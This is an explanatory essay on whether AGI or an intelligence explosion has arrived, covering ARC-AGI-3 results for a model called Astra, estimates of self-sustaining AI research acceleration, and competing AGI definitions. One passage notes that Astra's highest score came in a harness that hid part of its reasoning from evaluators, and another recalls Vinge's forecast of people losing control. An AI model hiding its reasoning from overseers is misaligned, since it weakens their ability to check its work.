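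AI systems perform unevenly even in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests that AI companies published with recent models. The models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but had low pass rates on complex debugging problems.

The same paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The survey is weak evidence about Simon's forecast, which was about what machines can do. Firms can be slow to use a capable machine, and for most of those three years they had much weaker models than Astra.

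It is also unclear how much help a machine may have. Coding agents can write features and fix bugs by themselves, but typically only after a user gives them a task. Most employees also work on tasks that others set, so this alone should not disqualify a machine. But if a person has to check and correct every result, it is hard to say that the machine can do the work.

### Superhuman at some things

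Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with the cleverest people, but most of the recent comparisons are with ordinary people. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

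The human players were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. Astra therefore did better than a typical player who completed the level, but we don't know how it would compare with the best. Even if Astra beat the best player, it would have shown superiority in only one kind of game, while Good required superiority in every intellectual activity. The models in the debugging tests had low pass rates, so they were not ultraintelligent. Nobody has shown that Astra is free of such weaknesses, and the burden of proof is on anyone who calls it ultraintelligent.

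Vinge's 1993 definition is less clear because he never specified how broad a greater-than-human intelligence must be. Astra qualifies if it only has to surpass people at some demanding intellectual tasks, but not if it has to surpass them at nearly everything. Under the narrower requirement, much older chess programs qualify too.

His distinction between a fast mind and a better one is also relevant. While playing, Astra wrote itself notes in shorthand that recorded where objects were and which moves to make in what order, and ARC Prize's staff could read and explain them. This is some evidence against strong superhumanity, since a mind of that kind should produce work that people cannot follow even after years of study. The evidence is limited, though, because Astra got its highest score in a version of the test that hid part of its reasoning from ARC Prize.

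The later stages Vinge described have not arrived. He expected people to lose control of events soon after the first superhuman mind appeared. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), so he evidently believed that people could still choose how fast to go.

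### Whether the explosion has begun

AI helps to build AI. OpenAI says Astra is its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. But this feedback loop does not by itself amount to an intelligence explosion, since nearly every technology contributes to its own improvement in some way.

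Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three events that people often confuse. AI research becomes *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Progress becomes a *self-sustaining acceleration* when AI alone can speed it up, without more people or computers. They use *intelligence explosion* only for capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may not, because ideas can become harder to find and other inputs can run short.

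They made a rough estimate of whether a self-sustaining acceleration is under way. Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and works roughly like this:

1. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with about a third as much computing each year. In other words, efficiency triples.
2. Each tripling adds about seven points to the index.
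3. In the past, developers had to triple their research effort each year to keep this up.
4. So progress can sustain itself if seven more points on the index triple the productivity of research. This requires each point to add about 15%.

From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the researchers estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Seven points then don't quite double research productivity, so companies still have to supply more people and computers. In the paper's model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and it has to exceed 1:

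return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI = 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

This is the best available reason to think that an explosion has not begun, but it rests on uncertain assumptions. Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. The paper lists one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the acceleration has already started. The threshold rises if research effort has grown faster than the calculation assumes. It may well have, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

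The researchers think that the 9% has been rising and that a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future. The acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before, so overall efficiency would only double. The result would be what the researchers call a "growth spurt".

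AI might also accelerate only in a narrow area. It could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check each result, without improving much at work that is harder to check. This would resemble the narrower version of Good's argument, but it would not meet Vinge's later definition, because the machines might still be mediocre at most other things.

### The dispute over AGI

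The argument over AGI had started well before Astra. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They began with an informal definition of general intelligence, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accepted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and argued that we should judge machines as we judge people, by what they say and do.

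A summary by Erika Johnson for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. At the first, a system can hold an adequate conversation; at the second, it wins gold medals in olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several subjects; at the third, it makes revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues thought the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third, which few people reach.

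They also argued that AGI needs neither goals of its own nor a body. They compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they said answered accurately but only when asked. They added that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Daniel Story replied in a comment on Daily Nous that the claim about bodies conflicts with their own definition, because some of the cognitive tasks people do involve controlling a body. An alien that couldn't do those tasks might be intelligent without being an AGI. The word "almost" in the definition might resolve the conflict, but only if those tasks are few.

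Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accused Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They wrote that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high test scores do not show such competence. Developers can train models on material very similar to the test, and the models may then do badly when conditions change slightly. In one medical study, models stayed accurate even when important information was missing, which suggests they were not relying on it.

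Their other main argument is that the same answer can come from very different processes. In a study of how people and models rate news sources, the two often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers. This is a good objection if it means that models will make worse mistakes elsewhere, but it is less convincing against machines that reason in an unfamiliar way and reliably get things right.

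The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, would not accept even that. He imagines a machine that looks up its replies in an enormous table, which lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. The machine would give excellent answers without any intelligence. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. A forecaster can ignore this distinction, because a machine that did everything an intelligent one does would have the same effects.

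Some of the evidence from Marcus and his colleagues soon became dated. They cited studies of jobs and productivity from 2023 to 2025 and doubted that models could cope with novelty. Astra's results in September were on unfamiliar games, which is much closer to what they had asked for. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

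### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the test. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model has to decide what to write down and carry forward. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve its hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations.

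OpenAI's features also made the score depend much less on how long the model reasoned. In the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared the 99.9% with an earlier model's score of 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol). The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the newer model's 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times as high.

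People can disagree about whether the features for managing memory are part of the system under test, though nobody disputes either of Astra's scores. ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Someone who wants to know what the product can do would reasonably prefer the higher score, since customers buy the model together with its software.

### Facts and definitions

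Many of the other disagreements are also about definitions, though some would be settled by better evidence.

| Disagreement | Facts or definitions? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Must AGI set its own goals? | Definitions | Both sides agree that models mostly wait for a user |
| Must it have a body? | Definitions | Both sides know that language models don't have one |
| Are good answers enough if the process is unlike ours? | Definitions | Maudlin's table answers perfectly by assumption |
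| Do the latest models fail when a task changes slightly? | Facts | Researchers can change the task and see |
| Can a child do simple things that Astra can't? | Facts | Somebody can look for examples |
| Is AI research speeding up by itself? | Facts | Companies could publish the missing data |

The fifth comes from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If he is right, what follows depends on the definition. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities but would be compatible with Chen and colleagues' "almost all".

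Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" with Astra but did not define AGI, which leaves his claim too vague for any fact to count against it. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He does, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. That is a reason to examine the claim, but it does not make the claim false.

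Critics can change their standards too. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus helped write a definition of AGI and then turned to ten harder requirements from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus himself accuses others of lowering the standard. Both accusations could be correct, because there was never an agreed standard.

### Levels and percentages

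Two groups of researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI in 2023. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, they separated depth, or how well a system performs, from breadth, or how many kinds of task it can do. Above systems with no AI at all, their levels of performance are:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
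- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A chess program can be superhuman in the narrow sense and useless at everything else, so the scheme can describe a system that excels in one field without calling it AGI. The levels make claims about Astra clearer, but to place it on the general scale, someone would still have to choose a representative set of cognitive tasks and compare Astra's performance with that of people skilled at each.

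*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and a large group that includes Marcus, gives AI systems a percentage score instead. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which uses a century of test results to divide human intelligence into broad abilities. The researchers adapted tests that psychologists use on people and gave ten abilities equal weight. A score of 100% means a system matches a well-educated adult.

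| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
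| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's scores on individual abilities are more useful than its total. It got full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, the ability to learn something new and retain it. GPT-5 is also superhuman in some ways that the total doesn't reflect, because no ability can add more than 10%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new should count as generally intelligent. Such a system could still score 90% if all ten abilities are weighted equally. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores instead of their sum, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored zero, and the total would not have shown two years of rapid progress. Neither method is obviously right, because the sum is better for measuring progress, while the lowest score is a better guide to whether a system can replace a person in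 a job that needs every ability.

Two totals are a very weak basis for a forecast. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line through both scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But memory storage had not improved at all, and no system can reach 100% without it, so a forecast should consider when that ability will arrive.

Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also does not state whether a system may rely on a carefully written prompt. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, prompting GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona roughly doubled how often it passed for human.

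### The old words in public use

"Singularity" and "superintelligence" have spread from mailing lists to company announcements and diplomacy, usually without their old definitions. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that we were already "past the event horizon". He then predicted what AI would do over the next few years, which would be impossible past the prediction horizon Vinge described. Altman meant that rapid progress had begun and felt less strange than people had expected. This is closest to the old idea of accelerating change, which doesn't require a superhuman mind.

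Altman has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". He told an interviewer that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Bostrom set the threshold for superintelligence far above the best human brains. Because a ramp has no such threshold, a forecast of when we will be on it can't be wrong.

Kurzweil still gives the dates he chose decades ago, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The 2029 date is easier to defend now than when he chose it, but how well it holds up depends on the test. If a five-minute Turing test is enough, his prediction was several years too cautious, but the result is still open under the rules of his own bet.

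Governments have not agreed on terms either. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese government's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name covers only superintelligence, which does not yet exist by Bostrom's definition, while the Chinese name also covers current AI systems.
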